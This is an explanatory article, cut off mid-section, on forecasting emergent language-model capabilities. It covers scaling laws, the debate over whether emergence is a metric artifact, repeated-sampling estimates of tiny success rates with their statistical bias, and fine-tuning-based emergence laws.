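# Forecasting emergent AI capabilities with repeated sampling and fine-tuning

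## Why some capabilities seem to appear without warning

Language models gain many abilities gradually as developers make them larger and train them on more text. Other abilities, called emergent capabilities, seem to arrive all at once. Every small model in a family fails a test, and then a larger one passes much of it. Forecasting an emergent capability means estimating, while every available model still fails, how much a model must improve before it starts to succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to do this by sampling small models' answers thousands of times. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead gave weak models extra training on the task. Snell and colleagues intended such forecasts for several users, including developers choosing training data and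 policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous capabilities such as deception or writing malicious software.

### Pretraining and its loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts, and a lower loss is better. The loss for a single token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. It is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is 0.69 nats. If it gave 10%, the loss is 2.3 nats.

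This number is very regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that for images, video and mathematics problems the power law fitted well once they added a constant. Hu and colleagues write the combined law as

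$$L = cN^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary), $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants fitted to the data, and $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Henighan and colleagues read $L_0$ as the entropy of the data, meaning its inherent unpredictability: many sentences have several reasonable next words, and even a perfect model could not know which one the writer chose. For language they could not yet put a meaningful value on it. The law is useful for forecasting because $\log(L - L_0)$ falls in a straight line against $\log N$. A developer can train a few cheap models, draw the line and read off the loss of an expensive one.

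Most people want to know whether the model can do some task, though, and they cannot tell that from a loss in nats. Two common ways to get a pretrained model to attempt a task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few worked examples and then an unsolved problem in the prompt, such as two solved additions followed by a third to complete, and the model continues the text without further training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters.

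### The flat part of the curve

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. One of the paper's examples is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but the rise came at 68 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another such curve, with accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

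Forecasters can extend the trend of a falling loss curve, but a row of zeros on a test doesn't show whether the next model will have the ability, whether it will take a thousand times more compute, or whether no amount of scaling will produce it. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which flat scores misled experts. Given one example in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

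Model size also doesn't reliably predict where the threshold lies. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Much of the later work therefore measures scale by pretraining loss. In that work, the point of emergence is the loss at which the score starts to rise above its floor.

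Where that floor lies depends on the test. These are the ones that matter for the two forecasting methods:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write Python functions that pass automatic tests | Zero |
| APPS | Solve harder programming problems, also checked by running the code | Zero |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics word problems and give the answer freely | Practically zero |
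| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer five-option questions about everyday knowledge | 20% |
| CoLA | Judge whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable | Above zero in accuracy, since there are only two answers; zero on the correlation score often used instead |
| BIG-bench | More than 200 varied tasks from many contributors | Depends on the task |

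Small gains are hard to detect on a benchmark where guessing earns points. Suppose a model knows the answer to one MMLU question in a thousand and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 25.075%. A tester would need more than a million questions to distinguish that from 25% with any confidence, and MMLU has about 14,000. On HumanEval, a model with equally slight ability would sometimes write a working program, and even one working program is hard to attribute to luck.

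### A smooth trend that looks like a jump

Measured accuracy can look flat as models grow even while their true accuracy is rising, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model of size $N$, in arbitrary units, answers a question correctly with probability $\exp(-8N^{-0.5})$, and each model answers 100 test questions once each.

| Model size | True success rate | $-\ln$ of success rate | Chance of scoring zero out of 100 |
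|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 8 | 97% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4 | 16% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 2 | Practically none |
| 64 | 37% | 1 | Practically none |

The third column falls steadily, halving each time the model grows fourfold. On logarithmic axes its values form a straight line, just as the reducible part of the loss does. But on the test, the smallest model almost certainly scores zero, the next one gets a couple of questions right or perhaps none, and then the scores rise sharply.

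The cause is the test's resolution, the smallest difference in success probability it can detect. A test of 100 questions, each answered once, has a resolution of about one percentage point, and the smallest model's success rate is about thirty times smaller than that. It would take about 3,000 answers to see one success on average. The number of answers needed rises quickly for smaller models, and a model a quarter the size of the smallest one would succeed about once in nine million attempts.

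### Is emergence produced by the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported jumps in capability result mainly from the choice of metric and too few test questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the probability that a model gets a single token right, which rises smoothly with scale. On many tests, an answer is correct only if a whole string of tokens matches the target. If the answer has $k$ tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the single-token probability raised to the power $k$. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the published curves qualitatively. The invented example fits this explanation if the answer is eight tokens long. The four models then get each token right 37%, 61%, 78% and 88% of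 the time. A score that counted wrong tokens would fall from about five per answer to about one, without a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the models by exact accuracy, performance showed the familiar jump on longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to change to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. They also kept accuracy as the metric and generated more test questions. All four models then scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. This second experiment matters more for forecasting because it makes the trend measurable in accuracy itself, the quantity one wants to predict.

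Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published claims about BIG-bench. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. This suggests that the choice of metric matters, but the share would also be high if BIG-bench scored most of its tasks with those two metrics. Rescoring the model's answers provides stronger evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. They concluded that the reported cases were probably products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

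Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They found that the loss on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still near random. But they could not predict from this the scale at which the scores would start to rise, which is what forecasters need to know.

Hu and colleagues and Snell and colleagues both stress this point. A program with one wrong token usually fails, and knowing that the edit distance is falling does little to help its user. When exact success matters, a smooth substitute metric helps only to the extent that someone can convert it back into exact success. Hu and colleagues accept the other half of the argument, about resolution, and build their method on it.

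Some thresholds also survive a change of metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them at many points during training. Models of different sizes but equal loss scored about the same, which is the main reason for using loss as the measure of scale. On eight of their twelve benchmarks the scores improved from the outset. On the other four, which were MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. (That number belongs to their text and their way of cutting it into tokens, and does not carry over to other model families.)

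Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option still began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement does not reflect skill. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a drop below 0.75 indicates skill, and that also began at the threshold.

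This is good evidence that changing the metric does not remove every threshold, but it covers a narrow set of tasks. Both rescored benchmarks are four-option exams, and GSM8K, where answers are free-form, did not get the same check. Snell and colleagues add one more benchmark, having seen emergence on CommonsenseQA as well as MMLU under a probability-based metric. In Du and colleagues' curves, scores also climb gradually rather than jump once they rise above their lowest level. That doesn't help a forecaster, because the scores are still flat before the climb begins.

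### The GPT-4 forecast

By the time of this dispute one developer had already forecast a capability and not just a loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. The first was GPT-4's final loss, extrapolated from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The second was its pass rate on HumanEval problems, extrapolated from models trained with at most one thousandth. For the pass rate OpenAI used the relationship

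$$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the left-hand side is an average over a set of problems $P$. This is the pattern of the invented example, with compute in place of size: the success rate itself bends upwards, and its negative logarithm falls as a power law.

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

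OpenAI's forecast spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, but the fit included only problems that every model in it had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. OpenAI set this restriction because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. The method gave no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where an emergent capability would have appeared. OpenAI also published too little for others to repeat the work. Later papers, such as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), tested the same idea publicly.

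### Measuring more finely or changing the model

A forecaster whose models all score at the floor has two options. One is to measure the same models more finely. Hu and colleagues do this by repeatedly sampling answers to each question until some are correct, which lets them measure a success rate as low as one in ten thousand instead of recording it as zero. The method works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally and guessing does not, so it can't be used on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

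The other option is to change the model so the ability appears earlier. Snell and colleagues fine-tune weak models on different amounts of task data, measure how far each amount shifts the point of emergence, and extrapolate to estimate where that point should be for a model given only a few examples in its prompt. This method can be used with multiple-choice tests, and the weak models don't need to show any success before fine-tuning. But the forecaster is observing models with training that the future model will not get, and has to assume that the effect of that training shrinks predictably as the amount of data decreases.

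## Measuring very small success rates by repeated sampling

Small language models can solve more problems than ordinary tests suggest if they get enough attempts. Hu and colleagues first tested four openly available models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task in which the model names a film from emojis describing its plot. All four models scored zero out of 41 with one randomly sampled answer per question, but with 10,000 answers per question they named the right film at least once on 31 to 39 of the 41. On Date Understanding, in which the model works out a date from a short description, the count rose from at most 2 out of 50 to between 37 and 46.

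The number of questions a model solves at least once depends on how many attempts the tester allows, and it is not a success rate. No fixed number of attempts suits every question. Ten thousand attempts are far more than necessary for a question the model gets right half the time, but too few for one it gets right once in 100,000.

### Sampling until an answer passes

PassUntil, the procedure that Hu and colleagues propose, lets the number of attempts depend on the difficulty of the question:

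1. Sample one answer at random from the model.
2. Check it immediately, for instance by running the program it contains.
3. Repeat until $r$ answers have passed, or until the number of attempts reaches a cap. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2, with a cap of $10^4$ attempts on HumanEval and $10^5$ on the other tasks.
4. Record the number of attempts, $K$, and report $r/K$ as the success rate.

If $r$ is 1 and the first correct answer comes on the 4,000th sample, the score for that question is 1/4,000, or 0.025%. A question that reaches the cap without a correct answer scores zero. The score for the whole test, written PU, is the average over its questions.

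Repeated sampling estimates a model's total probability of solving a problem without anyone having to list the correct answers. The model's token probabilities give the probability of any particular token sequence, but a programming problem has many correct solutions, and the model can produce even a single solution as several different sequences. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can build the string "123" from one, two or three tokens.

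### From the loss law to a law for success rates

Measuring small success rates only helps a forecaster who knows what curve they should follow. Hu and colleagues derive one from the power law for loss. The probability that a model writes a given answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is $e$ to the power of minus the token's loss. If every token's loss follows the power law with its own constants, then

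$$\text{PU} \approx \prod_i \exp\left(-c_i N^{-\alpha_i} - L_{0,i}\right)$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens of the answer and $N$ is the number of parameters. Using a single product already assumes that one correct answer is so much more probable than the others that the rest don't matter. Hu and colleagues also assume that a good enough model would be certain of the answer, so that every $L_{0,i}$ is zero, and that all the tokens improve at the same rate, so that every $\alpha_i$ equals the same $\alpha$. The exponents then add up, and the result is the task scaling law:

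$$\text{PU} \approx \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}), \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln \text{PU}) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

A forecaster can extend this line from small models to a larger one, just as they can with loss. For HumanEval and models trained only on code, Hu and colleagues fitted $\exp(-3.54N^{-0.29})$, with $N$ in billions. Each doubling of model size cuts $-\ln \text{PU}$ by about 18%. The fitted success rate rises from 0.009% at 36 million parameters to 4.4% at 1.5 billion.

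The assumptions are strong, and the first is false for programming. The derivation justifies trying this curve, but we need the measurements to tell whether it fits.

### Forecasting the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. Series 1 was trained on code alone and series 2 on a mixture of code and general text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the seventh model's performance.

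The forecast extrapolated only a short distance in compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so by the paper's figures the 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 times as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of a thousand in compute. By the same arithmetic, the six smaller models used to make the forecast together took nearly 60% as much compute as the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

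Hu and colleagues made each forecast in two ways. For the dataset-level fit, they averaged the success rates over all questions and fitted one line to the averages. For the instance-level fit, they fitted a separate curve to each question, forecast each question and averaged the forecasts.

| Task and series | Measured success rate | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
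|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 9.3% | 0.05987 | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 21% | 0.04402 | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 9.0% | 0.00352 | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 8.7% | 0.003112 | 19% |

Separate curves help because questions differ so much in difficulty. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard problem, it was zero in the three smallest models and only 0.8% at 1.5 billion parameters. Easy problems account for most of the average success rate at small sizes, but their success rates can't exceed 100%, so a single line fitted to the averages extrapolates growth that will soon slow. As this implies, the dataset-level forecasts were too high in three of the four cases. In the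 fourth, Emoji Movie, the single line's forecast was too low but still more accurate than that of the separate curves.

The instance-level fit cannot be used for a question that no small model ever passes, because there is no curve to extend. For these questions, Hu and colleagues use the loss on a reference answer, which they can measure even when the model never produces that answer. They take the questions that have both a loss and a non-zero success rate, and fit the negative log of the success rate as proportional to the loss. For HumanEval in series 1, the fit is $-\ln \text{PU} = 0.22L$, where $L$ is the loss summed over the tokens of the reference solution. They then extrapolate each question's loss to the larger model and convert it into a success rate.

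The constant 0.22 also shows roughly how far the assumption of a single correct answer is from true. If the reference program were the only one that passed, the constant would be 1. A summed loss of 40 nats would then mean a success rate of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, and no practical amount of sampling would find a correct program. The fitted relationship instead gives about 0.015%. For Date Understanding, where a question usually has one right answer in one format, the constant is 0.96. Hu and colleagues do not claim that loss could replace sampling. The relationship is loose for individual questions, and establishing it requires measuring success rates.

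These are good forecasts, but none of the four spanned a visible jump in ability. They concern abilities that were still small or already visible. The largest model solved Emoji Movie, the task usually cited as emergent, 0.26% of the time, so it would most likely score zero on an ordinary test of 41 questions. On HumanEval, the largest model used for the fit already scored about 4%.

### Accelerated emergence

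The jumps were in another set of tasks, eight small BIG-bench tests called Unnatural In-context Learning, in which the model has to pick up an odd rule from examples in the prompt. The Dates test requires it to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and the Identity test requires it to copy out a list of letters. Hu and colleagues ran PassUntil on 20 questions from each of the eight tests. On Dates and Identity, the success rate rose from near zero to near 100% within the range of model sizes they had trained.

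These curves did not follow the task scaling law. On five of the eight tests, $\ln(-\ln \text{PU})$ fell more and more steeply as $\ln N$ grew, rather than in a straight line. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. One of the five, in which "10 - 10 =" has the answer 20, is odd because they report that larger models did worse on it. On the other three tests, one or both of the two smallest models never passed a question in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape. For all these tests, Hu and colleagues fitted curves to models they had already measured and made no forecasts.

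To explain the shape they consider two ways in which a task could depend on simpler abilities. Suppose first that a task takes several reasoning steps, all of which must succeed, and that the success rate of each step follows the task scaling law. The probabilities multiply, so the values of $-\ln \text{PU}$ add:

$$\ln(-\ln \text{PU}) = \ln \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$$

Hu and colleagues prove that this curve is convex, so progress slows as models grow, unless all the steps improve at the same rate. It slows because the fast-improving steps soon stop limiting performance, while the slow ones continue to limit it. Multi-step reasoning can still produce an apparent jump on an ordinary accuracy plot, but it can't produce accelerated emergence if the individual steps follow the law.

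Suppose instead that the network contains several circuits, parts that each solve the task in their own way, and that the model succeeds as often as its best circuit does. The model's $-\ln \text{PU}$ is then the smallest of the circuits' values, and Hu and colleagues prove that its curve is concave. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster eventually overtakes the others, and from then on the model's performance on the whole task improves at the faster rate.

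An invented example shows both effects. Let ability A have $-\ln \text{PU} = 8N^{-0.25}$ and ability B have $32N^{-1}$, with $N$ in arbitrary units.

| Model size | A alone | B alone | Both needed | Better of the two | Success rate with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 0.35% |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 61% |

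A forecaster who measured the models of size 1 and 4 perfectly and drew a straight line through the results would predict a success rate of 6% at size 64, but the real rate would be 61%. Better resolution wouldn't help, because B has no effect on the small models' scores.

The evidence that real models work this way is thin. Hu and colleagues fitted a smoothed combination of two circuits to the curves and found that it matched better than the straight line. But the combination has four adjustable constants, two more than the line, and there were at most seven models to fit, so a closer match was to be expected. They did not look for the circuits inside the networks, and they describe their validation as superficial. They conclude that a curve fitted to the early stage of an ability might stop holding if a stronger circuit that nobody knows about takes over.

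### Is the estimate itself reliable?

Statisticians have long studied the sampling scheme behind PassUntil as inverse binomial sampling. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) traces it to work by Haldane in 1945 and gives $r/K$ as the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate that would make the observed $K$ most probable. Hu and colleagues prove the same thing. Even so, $r/K$ is too high on average. An earlier version of their paper, *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), called the score unbiased, but defined it using the expected value of $K$, which a tester could learn only by repeating the whole procedure many times.

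The size of the bias follows from a short calculation, which is not in the paper. With $r = 1$ and a true success rate of $p$, the first pass comes on attempt $k$ with probability $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, and the score is then $1/k$. The average score is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, p(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{p \ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

With $r = 1$ and $p = 10^{-4}$, the average score is about 9 times the true rate, because runs that pass early by luck get very high scores. One run in 10,000 passes on the first attempt and scores 100%, which alone adds 0.01 percentage points to the average, as much as the true rate. With $r = 2$, the average score is about twice the true rate when $p$ is small.

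There are simple repairs. Mendo and Hernando note that $(r-1)/(K-1)$ is unbiased, which works for $r$ of 2 or more (with $r = 1$ it is useless, since it always gives zero). One can also estimate the logarithm directly, which suits a law written in terms of $\ln p$. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, show that sampling until the first success is enough for an unbiased estimate of $\ln p$. For $r$ of 2 or more, *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives the formula

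$$\widehat{\ln p} = -\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

Hu and colleagues do not show how much the bias affected their results, or which tasks used $r = 1$. The forecasts and the measured values could be similarly inflated, and might then agree even though both are too high. The bias probably did not create accelerated emergence. If a task follows the law exactly, scoring it with $r = 1$ makes the line about a sixth steeper at low success rates, by a similar calculation, but hardly bends it.

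The HumanEval results may not have this bias. The nine non-zero success rates that Hu and colleagues report for the easy and the hard problem are all multiples of 1/1,600, and one of them is 0.350625, which $r/K$ cannot equal if $r$ is 1 or 2. The rates seem to come from a fixed sample of 1,600 answers per problem, which would not produce the bias. If so, the measured 5.99% would still have a random error of a few tenths of a percent, and the 0.05% agreement would be partly luck.

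### Where to spend the samples

Apart from the bias, a single pass gives a very imprecise estimate of a question's success rate. With $r = 1$ and a small $p$, 95% of scores fall between about a quarter of the true rate and 40 times it. Precision improves slowly as $r$ increases. Mendo and Hernando calculate that with $r = 10$ the best possible estimate is within a factor of 1.88 of the true rate 95% of the time. The average number of attempts is $r/p$, so getting ten passes on one question with a success rate of one in 100,000 would take a million answers on average. Averaging over many questions partly compensates for the imprecision, but Hu and colleagues' tests other than HumanEval had between 20 and 47 questions.

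Accidental passes can also easily distort very small success rates. PassUntil is limited to free-form tasks, but even these include questions that a model can pass by accident. Hu and colleagues counted an Emoji Movie answer as correct if the film's title appeared anywhere in it. Small models did as well as large ones on titles such as *It*, *Big* and *Soul*, because those words are common in ordinary text. They removed nine such films, along with three date questions whose answers the model could copy from the prompt. If a model passes one question in 50 by accident 1% of the time, its average success rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, which is about 20 times the smallest rates they measured (around 0.001%).

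In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe a more efficient way to use a limited number of samples. Their goal was to predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for values of $k$ much larger than the number of answers they could sample per question. For a question with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $k$ is large, the average pass@k across questions depends almost entirely on the hardest ones, because a model with a thousand attempts will almost certainly solve a question whether its success rate is 25% or 75%.

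Their method therefore gives the next attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Like PassUntil, this moves effort away from easy questions. But while PassUntil computes a separate ratio for each question, they assume that success rates across the test follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. This is called a beta-binomial fit. A question with no successes still contributes to the fit, because 500 failures are evidence of a lower success rate than 50 failures.

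Kazdan and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and programming problems from Code Contests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to check their predictions. Their predictions came closer to the recorded rates than those of two earlier methods. One of these, which extends a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%. Directing samples to hard questions helped a lot in simulations with many easy questions and a few very hard ones, but on the real data Kazdan and colleagues found its effect hard to separate from that of the better fit.

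Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check success rates below one in 10,000, and some of Hu and colleagues' small models had rates that low. They also predicted only how an existing model does with more attempts. In principle, using the fitted distributions in the task scaling law could improve forecasts of larger models, but they did not try this.

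## Fine-tuning smaller models to estimate when a capability will appear

Fine-tuning may still give a forecaster something to measure where repeated sampling doesn't work, as on MMLU. Snell and colleagues studied its effect on OpenLLaMA V1, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining) on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning.

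Either way, scores stayed flat until the pretraining loss had fallen far enough, and then rose. Fine-tuning moved this point of emergence to a higher loss, meaning a weaker model, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. With the full CoLA training set, even the weakest checkpoint was already past it. As in Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, and this held after fine-tuning too. A forecaster can therefore use checkpoints from one small model's training run instead of training several models.

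### The emergence law

The method treats the score as a flat line that bends upward:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the floor, $A$ is the slope above the floor, and $E$ is the loss at which the line bends. Real scores don't keep rising in a straight line, but the aim is to locate the bend, not to predict how good the model eventually becomes.

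The position of the bend depends on $D$, the number of fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues found that this formula, the emergence law, describes the dependence well:

$$E(D) = k \cdot \log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the data. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Choose at least six checkpoints of a small model, spread over its pretraining.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training data, from the full set down to the smallest subset that still shows a bend, which is often a few hundred examples. Use two different random subsets of each size.
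3. Fit all the constants to all the scores together, with more weight on the smaller subsets.
4. Set $D$ to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt and calculate $E$.

The fit can also include the same checkpoints' few-shot scores. These are all at the floor, which rules out any point of emergence that the checkpoints have already passed. Fine-tuning raises the floor slightly, and an extra constant in the fit accounts for this. On GSM8K, for example, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

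Suppose that $k = 0.02$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $C = 1.9$, with natural logarithms. These are invented values.

| Examples | Loss at the bend |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.43 |
| 500 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 1.94 |

If 500 examples is the smallest subset that shows a bend, the measurements cover 0.22 nats of movement and the forecaster has to extrapolate another 0.27, which is more than half of the total.

The last step also treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples, which has no theoretical justification. In practice, setting $D$ to 1 or to twice the number of prompt examples gave similar forecasts. Using the logarithm mattered more, since a power law in $D$ itself generally did worse.

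### Forecasts for the larger OpenLLaMA models

Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which all scored at or near the floor in few-shot tests. They then located the actual point of emergence by fitting a bent line to the few-shot scores of all three model sizes, and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of that point.

| Benchmark | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Error | 90% interval for the forecast | Lead in compute |
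|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9x |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3x |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9x |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3x |

The last column comes from a separate experiment without the later checkpoints. It compares the compute of the earliest model past the point of emergence with that of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

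All four forecasts met the standard, but 0.1 nats is a fairly wide margin. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, had losses of about 1.675 and 1.575, so 0.1 nats corresponds to roughly a factor of 2.6 in model size. A forecast that an ability would appear at 34 billion parameters would count as successful even if the ability appeared at 13 billion, or at somewhat more than 70 billion. By the same conversion, the error is a factor of about 1.9 in size on CoLA, about 1.5 on MMLU, and only about 3% on CommonsenseQA. These conversions are rough because the two series of models were trained on different text.

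On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the margin is about as wide as the lead, so simply predicting that the ability would appear in the next slightly better model might have worked too. Snell and colleagues don't compare their forecasts with a simple rule like this. The longer leads on MMLU and GSM8K are better evidence for the method, though they are still far shorter than OpenAI's thousandfold gap, which was for problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

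### How reliable the forecasts are

The 90% intervals missed the actual point of emergence on MMLU and CoLA. Snell and colleagues also calculated intervals by bootstrapping (refitting the law to many random resamples of the data), and those missed on the same two benchmarks. If the intervals were accurate and the tasks independent, two or more of the four would miss only about 5% of the time.

The ability appeared later than forecast on MMLU and earlier than forecast on CoLA, where it appeared in a weaker model than the interval allowed for. Forecasting too late, as on CoLA, is the more serious mistake for anyone watching for a dangerous capability.

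The width of the main intervals depends on a tuning choice as well as on the noise in the data, which is one reason to distrust it. The sampling program that produced the intervals was unstable until Snell and colleagues adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how far the sampled constants can stray from the best fit. They chose the largest value, out of seven, that kept the most common forecast close to the best fit.

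The forecasts also depend on which examples are in the fine-tuning subsets. Snell and colleagues repeated the fits using only one of the two random subsets of each size. With one set of subsets, all four forecasts still succeeded. With the other, three of the four failed, with errors of 0.18 nats on CoLA, 0.24 on MMLU and 1.56 on CommonsenseQA. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters are only 0.25 nats apart, so a forecast that is wrong by 1.56 is useless. CommonsenseQA had the smallest error when the fit included both subsets, so some of that accuracy must have been luck.

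Leaving out the latest checkpoints shows how far ahead the method works:

| Checkpoints left out | GSM8K error | MMLU error | CommonsenseQA error | CoLA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Last 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| Last 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| Last 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| Last 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

On GSM8K, the forecast failed narrowly without the last three checkpoints and succeeded again without the last four. The 3.9x lead is based on that isolated success. The best checkpoint used in that forecast had trained on 210 billion tokens, compared with 629 billion for the last successful forecast before the failure. Counting only the unbroken run of successes would cut the lead to about a third of that figure. According to the fitted bent line, three of the GSM8K checkpoints were also already past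 the point of emergence, but they scored below 3%, so a forecaster without the larger models would have judged them to be still at the floor.

These forecasts were also for models that already existed. Snell and colleagues compared versions of the law on the same four benchmarks they used to test it, so a new benchmark would be a harder test.

### Comparing training data and forecasting APPS

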